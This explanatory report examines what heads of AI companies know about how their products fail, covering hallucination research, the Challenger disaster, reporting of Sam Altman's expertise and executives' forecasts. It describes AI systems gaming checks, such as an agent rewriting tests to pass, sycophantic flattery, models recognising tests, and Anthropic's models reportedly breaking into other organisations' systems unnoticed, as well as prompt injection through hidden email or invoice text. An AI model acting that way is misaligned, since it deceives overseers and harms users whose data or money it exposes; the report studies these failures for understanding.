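# What the leaders of AI companies know about how their products fail, and how that knowledge is assessed

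## What a leader can know, and how bad news travels upward

The founders, chief executives and directors of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI decide when a system is ready for the public, describe its risks to customers and legislators, and sometimes answer in court for the harm it does. To do any of this well, they need to know how the system fails. Some trained as AI researchers and others came from business or investment, but nearly all now depend on other people to test the product and report what they find.

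Outsiders have trouble finding out how much a leader knows. A chief executive who says a product is safe may believe it, doubt it, or never have seen the test result that shows otherwise, and the statement reads the same in all three cases. Companies keep their internal messages and most of their test reports private. Leaders also have reasons to overstate or understate what they know. A founder who is raising money gains from seeming to understand the technology in detail, while a defendant in a lawsuit may gain from seeming to have had little to do with it.

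### Language models, agents and five ways they fail

Most of these products rest on a language model, a program that predicts text. It takes a passage, calculates a probability for every possible next fragment (a word or part of one), adds a likely fragment to the passage and repeats. Developers train the model rather than writing its answers or the rules for producing them. They run it over very large amounts of text and adjust billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. They then train it further on people's judgements, often by asking human raters which of two answers they prefer and adjusting the numbers to make the preferred answers more likely.

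An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. The model produces a command, ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent can mistakenly send an email or delete a file on its own, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it.

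A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. The best known is hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were fact. For example, a chatbot asked for a dentist who opens on Sundays might give a name, street and phone number that are all made up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student facing a hard exam question. Most tests of language models give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a guess can only help the score, and developers who train for high scores end up with a model that guesses. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, so at least one developer had this explanation in-house by September 2025, though its leaders may not have absorbed it.

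Prompt injection happens when text hidden in material that a model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a woman tells an agent to sort her email. One message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward her bank statements to a stranger, and the agent forwards them. This can happen because the model receives her request and the email as one stream of text, with nothing reliably separating them.

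Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the response is false or bad for the user. For example, a man tells a chatbot that he plans to put all his savings into a café on an empty street, and the chatbot praises his courage. This tendency comes partly from the human raters whose preferences are used to train the model. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable people find these systems, raters demonstrably prefer responses that agree with them, and training carries that bias into the model.

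Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. For example, an agent asked to fix code until it passes its tests might rewrite the tests instead. Reward hacking can also contribute to hallucination. Raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn more reward in training than an admission of ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) classes this effect as reward hacking.

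Finally, developers cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular output. Suppose two customers ask a bank's chatbot the same question in slightly different words and get opposite answers. The engineers can inspect every number in the model and every step of the calculation and still not find a reason to give either customer. Researchers have methods that recover parts of an explanation, but even a complete and honest report to the chief executive may not explain why the model answered as it did.

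Sycophancy and reward hacking are a particular problem for anyone who manages by figures, because both can look like success. Users may give a flattering chatbot high ratings, and an agent that cheats on a test gets a good score. Staff at the bottom of the organisation may then see nothing to report.

### Four kinds of knowledge

When people ask whether a leader "knew", they may mean any of four things:

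- how the technology works;
- which failure modes it has;
- that a particular failure has happened;
- how reliable the leader's own information is.

A leader can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A founder who wrote the training code for an early model understands in detail how prediction works, but may still know little about prompt injection, which matters mainly once a company connects its models to email and the web. A head of sales who could not explain training may know from a year of customer complaints that the product invents references and flatters people.

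A leader can learn of a particular failure without either sort of expertise. A chief executive who is told that the chatbot gave one customer another customer's address knows about that event, but may well take it for a one-off fault where an engineer would recognise a pattern.

Knowledge of one's own information is the least visible of the four, and technical skill does not supply it. A director with no scientific training may notice that she learned of the last three incidents from newspapers, and correctly conclude that the company's reports to the board leave things out. An expert who can derive the mathematics, list the failure modes and recall every incident report he received may not know how many reports never reached him. The machine learning course that would help the head of sales would not help this expert, because his problem is in the organisation below him.

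### Why warnings get lost

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran one of the first experiments on it in 1970. According to *The MUM Effect*, a summary by the consultancy The Decision Lab, their participants believed they had come to compare deodorants. While each participant worked, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, who was absent, should phone home for either good or bad news. After the experimenters left, the missing man, who was their accomplice, walked in. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told him there was a message. When the news was good, 82% also told him so, but when it was bad only 26% did, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

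Almost nobody suppressed the message, but most people left out the bad part when they delivered it. A warning might reach a chief executive in the same way, as word that the team is "looking into something" with the new release. In a 1972 follow-up experiment, which Head and colleagues also describe, 85% of participants told a neutral third person both that the call had come and what kind of news it brought. When the news was bad, only half told the person concerned. By analogy, engineers might discuss a defect openly among themselves but not with the executive whose launch it threatens.

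The analogy has limits, since these participants had no boss and the news concerned a stranger's private life. Researchers also disagree about the motive. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), an experiment with 165 pairs of women, found the effect among both friends and strangers, and its data best fitted the explanation that people want to make a good impression. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine telling a friend about an exam result. In the 309 responses he analysed, fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did. Promising not to punish staff for bad news addresses only their fear of blame.

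There is less research on settings closer to the workplace. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a large public utility in 1986. According to The Decision Lab's summary, staff distorted information less when they trusted their supervisor and more when their own role was unclear. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers and explicitly told them to pass on budget decisions. The students delivered bad news face to face more often than by phone or memo. They were undergraduates, and the news was travelling down the hierarchy, but the result hints that people behave differently when reporting is clearly their job.

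A warning can also be lost when everyone passes on exactly what they believe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had come back damaged from earlier flights, and on this one they failed to hold back hot gas. In a chapter of a history published by NASA (2006), Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from the people who could intervene, even when no one is hiding anything.

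NASA had a four-level review before every launch and several safety offices, but all of them relied on the project groups for engineering data and analysis. Those groups had examined the O-ring damage flight by flight and judged it acceptable each time, and the reviewers above them ratified that judgement. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) explains why the groups were not alarmed. Some signals were mixed, as when several clean flights followed a damaged one. Others were weak: the worst damage up to then came in January 1985, after three very cold nights on the launch pad, and engineers thought such weather unlikely to return. By the middle of that year erosion was occurring on every flight, and because it was so regular, the engineers believed they understood the joint. The leaders of an AI company are in a comparable position if they learn from a release review that a model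 passed its evaluations (structured tests of what it can do or how it behaves) while the testers' reservations stay in a file two levels below them.

The day before the Challenger launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a conference call. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked their analysis, and the Thiokol staff left the line to confer. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the advice. When Marshall's managers asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke, so the people in Alabama and Florida did not learn that the engineers in Utah still objected. The engineers did not know that, during the break, people in the other two states had expected the launch to be canceled, or that the senior decision-maker at Marshall had begun a list of people to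 call to stop it. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed managers for a flawed decision and for breaking rules about passing information upward. Vaughan concluded that it was "mistake, not misconduct", and noted that the engineers who objected that night had themselves recommended flying in earlier years. She also argues that top administrators share responsibility because they set the launch targets and budgets under which a tested seal with a known defect came to be seen as normal.

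The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, compared what people at different levels believed. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. On the managers' figure, as he observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. For the main engines alone he gave estimates from four groups:

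| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman documents how officials came to treat damage as evidence of a safety margin. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and Feynman took any erosion as a sign that nobody understood the joint and a reason for less confidence. He does not document the mum effect that popular accounts use to explain the gap in estimates, in which each level improves the number a little before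 passing it on. The manufacturer's engineers also do not fit the simple contrast between candid engineers and deluded managers.

He offered two explanations for management's figure but did not choose between them. NASA's managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the number, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. A reader who has only the published figure cannot tell whether a leader is exaggerating or the organisation has failed to inform them.

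### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a tester finds a serious fault, and the warning must pass through four levels of management to reach the chief executive. If the managers are fairly conscientious and each level has an 80% chance of passing the warning on, it has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the chief executive. For 90% of warnings to get there, each level would have to pass on more than 97% of those it receives.

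Suppose the company adds a second channel of the same kind, such as a safety team with its own four levels. If the two channels are independent, both fail with probability 0.59 × 0.59, or about 35%, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time. Removing two of the four levels from the original channel instead would do nearly as well, at 64%.

Much of that improvement depends on the two channels being independent. If both rely on the same first person to recognise the fault and report it, the 65% falls to 61%, and adding more such channels can't raise it above 80%. If the same pressure, such as a shared launch date, silences both channels in the same cases, the second adds nothing and the figure returns to 41%. NASA's safety offices were nominally a second channel, but they took their analysis from the project groups and their money from the organisation they were supposed to check. After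 the Challenger accident, NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters, but without the direct authority that the commission had asked for. The safety offices at its centres were still funded by the activities they oversaw when the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

The arithmetic also treats a warning as either intact or lost. Rosen and Tesser's participants mostly delivered half of one.

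### Evidence about what leaders knew

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a leader's knowledge from four kinds of source. Anonymous accounts are the weakest evidence on their own. Current or former employees who speak to a reporter anonymously may give the only account of a private meeting, but readers cannot judge their motives or positions, and several accounts may trace back to one person.

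Public statements have a name and a date attached, so they establish what a leader said and when. They are poor evidence of what the leader believed, as Feynman's two explanations show. They are more useful when they can be compared with what the company had on file that day.

Company incident reports are stronger evidence of what happened because the company has the logs, but it also chooses what to investigate and what to publish. The sentence "we became aware of the problem on Tuesday" can be accurate without specifying whether "we" means an engineer or the chief executive.

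Sworn testimony is the strongest of the four, since lying under oath is a crime and a questioner can press for an answer. But it depends heavily on which witnesses the questioners call. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) reports that some engineers had favoured the Challenger launch, but the commission called only those who had opposed it. Nearly 60% of the people its investigators interviewed never testified. Even honest witnesses could describe only what they had heard at their own end of the prelaunch teleconference.

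Vaughan corrected the commission's account using records from before the accident, which were among more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives. She checked three of the most controversial supposed rule violations against the agency's own procedures and found that the managers had followed them. Such records are better evidence than later recollections because they show what a person received before anyone knew the outcome. The equivalent records at an AI company are its internal messages, test results and review minutes, which the public seldom sees unless a court or an official investigation forces their release.

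## Sam Altman's technical knowledge, and whether a chief executive needs it

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a profile of OpenAI's chief executive by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The profile was mainly about his honesty, including his dealings with OpenAI's board, but two sentences about his technical knowledge also drew a lot of attention.

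### What the New Yorker reported

Farrow and Marantz wrote that, according to "many in his orbit", Altman "lacks extensive expertise in coding or machine learning". They added that "multiple engineers" recalled him "misusing or confusing basic technical terms". Both sentences appear in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s coworkers say he lacks experience in both programming*, a summary by the trade site Telecomlive.

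The two sentences include no names, no number of engineers and none of the terms, so a reader can't tell how serious the mistakes were. Someone who says "parameters" (the internal numbers that training adjusts) when he means "tokens" (the fragments of text a model reads) may have misspoken once, or may have misunderstood a budget for months.

This is still better evidence than a single anonymous remark. The reporters attribute the claim to several engineers, and according to IBTimes UK's *Selling Blind*, they spent 18 months on the article and interviewed more than 100 people. But engineers count a lot of technical knowledge as basic, and people who have fallen out with a chief executive may remember his mistakes better than his correct answers.

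In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, David Remnick, the magazine's editor, remarked to Marantz that Altman doesn't have much computer science knowledge, and asked what he contributes instead. Marantz did not dispute the description. He answered that Altman does what every entrepreneur does, bringing technical talent and investors together in a solvent company. Technical skill also got little weight in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast in which the two reporters and Kate Klonick, a law professor, concentrated on possible fraud, safety at OpenAI and national security.

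Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post on 10 April, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him admitting that he is "conflict-averse" and that he handled a conflict with an earlier board badly. None of the passages it quotes deals with programming or machine learning.

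### The headlines that followed

Other outlets strengthened the claim as they repeated it. Telecomlive changed "lacks extensive expertise" to "lacks experience" in its headline. Wilkins went further in *Sam Altman’s Coworkers Say He Can Barely Code*, and IBTimes UK wrote that Altman "Has No Clue How AI Tech Works". A person can lack extensive expertise in a subject and still know a fair amount about it, so the quoted sentences don't support Wilkins's version or IBTimes UK's.

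The outlets also disagree about how often he made mistakes. IBTimes UK reports that he "often" mixes up basic concepts, while Republic World's *Inside OpenAI* says he struggles "occasionally". Farrow and Marantz give no frequency in their two sentences, and they refer to terms rather than concepts. Someone who uses the wrong term for part of a system may still understand how that part fails.

Republic World adds that the critical views "are not universal" within the company, which is plausible, but it names nobody who disagrees with them. Neither Wilkins nor IBTimes UK gives a response from OpenAI. The details in the IBTimes UK article need checking, because it values the company at $80 billion in the same month that Klonick and colleagues discussed a stock market flotation at an estimated $1 trillion.

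The remaining evidence is a credible but vague report that Altman is not an expert in the technology, and it concerns only his knowledge of how language models work. He could confuse two terms and still know that chatbots flatter their users, or have read every incident report his staff sent him.

### How other leaders trained

Altman left Stanford's computer science programme after two years, as Wilkins notes. Several of his rivals also lack formal training in machine learning, so his background is less unusual than the headlines suggest.

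| Leader | Formal study | Technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Two years of computer science at Stanford | Co-founded Loopt, a location-sharing app, then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Left Harvard and then MIT without a degree | Chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, then of OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Physics at Stanford; doctorate at Princeton | AI research at Baidu, Google and OpenAI |
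| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Computer science at Cambridge; doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London | Video game design and AI research; shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Physics and economics at the University of Pennsylvania | Wrote software for his first company, Zip2 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Computer science and psychology at Harvard; left before graduating | Wrote the first version of Facebook |

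Only Amodei and Hassabis hold doctorates and made their careers in AI research. Most of the others have written software for a living, which is a different skill. Brockman described the gap in a 2019 blog post, *How I Became a Machine Learning Practitioner*. Throughout OpenAI's first three years, while he was its chief technology officer, he wanted to become a machine learning expert but made little progress. He succeeded only after months of full-time study and practice.

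*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and several colleagues published in 2016, is direct evidence that he knew about reward hacking early. It describes reward hacking as one of five problems for researchers to solve. But his training did not ensure that he heard about particular failures, since Anthropic's models later broke into other organisations' systems and the company did not notice at the time.

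### Do expert leaders do better?

The best-known evidence that chief executives need technical knowledge comes from hospitals. For her 2011 paper *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance*, the leadership researcher Amanda Goodall took the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders, and heart care and surgery) from a 2009 media ranking. She traced the careers of the 300 chief executives by hand and sorted them into physicians and professional managers. Hospitals run by physicians scored significantly higher on quality. In a 2016 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Goodall and two co-authors put the difference at about 25%.

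Goodall's explanation is that people who have done an organisation's core work can judge its quality, hire others who are good at it and win their respect. However, her study compared hospitals at a single point in time, and she acknowledged that it could not show that physicians make better leaders. Excellent hospitals may find it easier to attract eminent doctors to run them. The ranking also gave considerable weight to a hospital's reputation among specialists, which a famous physician in charge might improve without improving treatment. All the hospitals were near the top of their field, so the study can't show what separates a good hospital from a bad one.

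A second study, *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017) by Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Andrew Oswald, looked at ordinary supervisors. It used American and British surveys covering about 35,000 employees and workplaces in total. The researchers measured a boss's competence in several ways, such as whether the boss could do the employee's job if necessary and whether the boss had risen through the company. Competence predicted job satisfaction better than anything else they examined. Among employees who were surveyed repeatedly, satisfaction tended to rise when their supervisor's competence did, even if they stayed in the same job.

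A contented employee might also rate a mediocre boss generously, which would produce part of this pattern. And the study measured satisfaction among people who mostly worked directly under the boss they rated, while a chief executive may be five levels away from the person who finds a fault. The study may still bear on warnings, because an engineer may find it easier to trust a boss who understands the problem, and trust was associated with less distortion in Fulk and Mani's survey. Neither study tested that connection or included AI companies.

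### Judging experts instead

Many people think a chief executive doesn't need technical expertise. Korn Ferry's *Are Top Executives Faking AI Skills Too?*, which is about companies that use AI, quotes Paul Fogel, a partner at the consultancy, as saying "CEOs don't have to be tech savvy." The article compares the job to running a car company, which may not require knowing how to build a car. Alan Guarino, the firm's vice chairman, similarly advises directors to ask the right questions, listen to the answers and decide whether the company is being diligent, without meddling. However, companies that use AI share the problem of a faulty model with their supplier, whereas an AI developer is the supplier.

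Asking the right questions is harder than it sounds when the person asking can't assess the answers. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He suggested five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- whether further experts agree;
- what qualified people think of the experts, including their credentials;
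- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past records.

Suppose a safety team reports that hidden instructions take over a new agent in one attempt out of 50, and the product team replies that the attacks were unrealistic. A chief executive with no technical training could ask an outside laboratory to repeat the test, check whose bonuses depend on the launch date, and look up which team was right about the last two releases. She might then reach a sound decision without knowing how the attacks work. Goldman warned, though, that additional experts add little support if they merely repeat what others have told them, as three executives would if they all relied on the product team's summary.

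Being a good judge of experts helps little when the experts agree and are wrong, or when their disagreement never reaches the person in charge. A NASA reviewer with this skill would have had no dispute about the O-rings to settle. Feynman saw through the "safety factor of three" because he knew what engineers mean by a safety factor. An AI executive needs that sort of knowledge to ask, for example, whether a model passed a test because it was safe or because it had learned to recognise the test.

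The car comparison therefore shows less than it seems to. The head of a car company can leave the design of the brakes to engineers, but still has to know that brakes can fail on a wet road and what a rise in complaints about them might mean. Similarly, the head of an AI company needs a working knowledge of the main ways its products fail and of how its tests can give misleading results. That is much less than Amodei or Hassabis knows, and a chief executive without a science degree could learn it.

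### Why self-ratings are unreliable

Asking executives how well they understand AI is a poor way to find out whether they have this knowledge. Surveys mostly cover companies that use AI rather than those that develop it, and some that sound relevant measure something else. For example, Korn Ferry cites a finding that only 44% of chief executives consider their chief information officer "AI savvy", which measures their opinion of a colleague rather than their own knowledge. The consultancy Pearl Meyer polled 116 directors, executives and senior managers in May and June 2026. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 53% of the board members thought it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 34% of top executives. That suggests directors can be more confident than the people nearer the work, though the groups were small and nobody tested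 what they knew.

Even a survey that asked AI developers directly would face the problem that people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, and find out only when they try to explain it. *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, calls this the illusion of explanatory depth.

In the first experiment, 16 graduate students at Yale learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood a long list of devices and other items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that was hard without knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating. Finally they read an expert's explanation and reconsidered how much they had known at the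 start. Their ratings fell once they had to explain the devices.

The researchers also tested people's knowledge of procedures, film plots and facts such as the capitals of countries. Ratings for these fell much less, or not at all. People seem to judge whether they can name a capital more accurately than whether they can explain how a zip works. One reason may be that they mistake seeing a device's parts and using it successfully for understanding its mechanism. Most people also rarely have to explain a device in full, so they seldom discover the gaps in their understanding.

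An AI executive is in a similar position, because he uses the product daily, hears its vocabulary in every meeting and has engineers nearby who can explain what he doesn't know. Technical training may not protect him from overconfidence. Matthew Fisher and Keil found in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subjects, apparently because they did not realise how much they had forgotten. A founder who last trained a model eight years ago may be overconfident for the same reason.

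### Testing an executive's understanding

A board or a legislative committee could adapt Rozenblit and Keil's method. The executive would rate his understanding of several failure modes from one to seven, explain one of them from memory, and then rate it again. Because a rating that stays high could mean either knowledge or stubbornness, an independent engineer would mark the explanation against a list of points written beforehand.

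For prompt injection, the question might be: "Our agent reads suppliers' invoices and can make payments. Explain, step by step, how text in an invoice could cause a payment to a stranger, and what would stop it."

| Part of the answer | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Hackers get into the system, or the model makes a mistake | The model receives its instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates them |
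| Steps | "The AI gets tricked" | The hidden text changes what the model produces next; it produces a payment command, and ordinary software executes that command |
| Protection | "We have strong guardrails" | Training and filters stop some attacks but not all, so the software caps payments and requires a person to approve any new recipient |
| Remaining risk | "We take security very seriously" | The success rate in the latest tests, who ran them, and which attacks they left out |

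A follow-up question could serve the same purpose as the helicopter question: "If we told the model to ignore any instructions in invoices, would that solve the problem?" Someone who has memorised a definition may well say yes, while someone who understands the mechanism would point out that the new instruction is more text in the same stream, so it may make attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that they fail.

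Executives could rehearse a question they expected, so the committee would have to choose the failure mode on the day. A poor answer in public might also reflect nerves or a lawyer's advice to say little. The question covers how the technology works and fails, but even a perfect answer would not show whether anyone had told the executive about an invoice that fooled the agent last week. To find that out, the committee would have to ask when he last heard of such a case and from whom, then compare his answer with the company's incident log.

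## Forecasts by AI executives that hallucination would be solved

An examination like that needs the executive's cooperation, but public forecasts are already on record. Between 2023 and 2026, several heads of AI companies predicted when language models would stop hallucinating, or claimed that the models already had. Enough time has passed to check most of those statements.

### What the executives said

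| Speaker | Date and setting | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI | June 2023, post on X | Hallucinations will be "largely eliminated by 2025" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2023, campus talk in Delhi | "I think it will take us a year and a half, two years." |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 23 November 2024, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | A solution is "several years away" |
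| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025, press briefing in San Francisco | "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans" |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Early 2026, CNBC interview | "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." |

Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?" to his post. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the industry, said he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 wager and had no reply. Crovitz reprints the exchange in *AI gets accurate*, including a later post in which Marcus reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as allowing errors 20% of the time. If Marcus's account is right, few readers of the original post would have guessed that definition.

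Altman was answering Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent South Asian recipes and was worried about hallucinated ingredients. According to O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt …*, Altman expected to get the problem to "a much, much better place" in that time, after which "we won't still talk about these". Basheer (2023), in *“We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem,” Says Sam Altman*, gives a firmer version: "We will fix the hallucination problem; may take a year or two." O'Brien's quotation is probably closer to what Altman said, because it is longer and keeps his hesitations.

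Nvidia, which Jensen Huang runs, makes the chips on which most developers train their models. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* reports that in his Hong Kong talk, Huang linked solving hallucination to more computing power, which Nvidia sells. HKUST gives the date of the talk. In 2026, he claimed that AI no longer hallucinates, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*.

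Amodei's statement compares models with people and makes no prediction about hallucination. He begins with "It really depends how you measure it" and adds that models hallucinate "in more surprising ways" (*AI models hallucinate less than humans*, Business Ghana, reprinted from TechCrunch). Business Today (2025) reports that he also cited studies in which Anthropic's Claude models answered verifiable questions more accurately than human participants.

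People with research training made optimistic forecasts too. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Raza Habib, a former Google researcher who ran a start-up, had predicted that hallucination would be solvable within a year.

### Why models keep making things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the September 2025 paper that compares models to students taking exams, also contains a mathematical argument. Kalai and colleagues begin with a task easier than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid. In their test, half the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are picked at random, each with equal probability, from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can be used to classify these statements, because it assigns a probability to each one. A statement counts as accepted if its probability is greater than one divided by the number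 of plausible falsehoods.

Suppose there are 1,000 plausible falsehoods, so each makes up 1/2,000 of the quiz. If the model accepts one of them, it must produce that falsehood more than once in every 1,000 outputs. The mistake therefore counts at least twice as heavily in the model's writing as in the quiz. A similar argument covers true statements that the model rejects, and together they give this bound:

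error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − (valid statements ÷ falsehoods) − δ

The last two terms are often small. A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones (the right date and "I don't know"), so the ratio of acceptable to wrong answers is about half a percent. A model that misjudges 10% of the birthday statements in the quiz will then have an error rate of at least 19.5% minus δ when it writes birthdays itself.

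The term δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect errors after this stage even if every training document is accurate.

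The number of errors a model makes depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For such arbitrary facts, the paper adapts Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If one in five sightings in a naturalist's notebook is of a species recorded only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that her next sighting will be of a species she has never recorded. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has been through only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

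The full theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the training data grows. With a million training examples, the 20% floor falls to about 8%, again minus δ. With a billion, it falls only to about 19%.

The theory fits some observations better than others. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, as the theory predicts for facts that training text repeats constantly. But they have often invented references to books and articles, even though authors and publishers also repeat real references in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest in the *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

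### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers try to remove these errors in later training, but they also choose between models partly by their scores on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both know 50 of the answers. On the other 50 questions, one model says "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a 30% chance of being right each time. The cautious model scores 50 and the guesser scores about 65, although the guesser also gives about 35 wrong answers.

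Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 version mistakenly gives it as 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score when a wrong answer costs 3 points |
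|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with even a 30% chance of being correct has a higher expected score than not answering. Under the new rule, answering raises the expected score only when that chance is above 75%. The guessing model in the example drops from 65 points to −40, while the cautious model keeps its 50.

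Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as the 3-point penalty. The models abstained more often as the stakes rose. But all four scores were negative when converted to the penalty scale, so each model would have done better by answering nothing.

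### Assumptions and objections

The mathematics assumes that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to state each fact. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but according to the paper, real conditions would probably produce more errors. More importantly, the bounds apply only to the first stage of training. They don't show how many errors a finished product must make, since later training can teach a model to abstain.

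*Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, on which the later work builds, has no standard of truth apart from the training documents. Under its definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper mostly avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start, but someone still has to say which are which.

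Other critics, including The Decoder, describe hallucination as a by-product of the way language models work. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien in 2023 that it "isn't fixable", because the models only ever produce likely strings of words and are right by chance. In OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but deny that hallucination is inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would have little commercial value.

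Changing the grading may also be less effective than the authors hope. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges that real users seldom state how confident they want an answer to be. It also places much of the blame on tests that the whole industry shares. OpenAI, where most of the authors worked, could penalise wrong answers in its own training without waiting for public leaderboards to change, although its models might then drop in the rankings.

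### Hallucination rates by 2026

The experiment in *Nature* used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. One asks in which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and then abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply the following shares of all questions, with the remainder unanswered:

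| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
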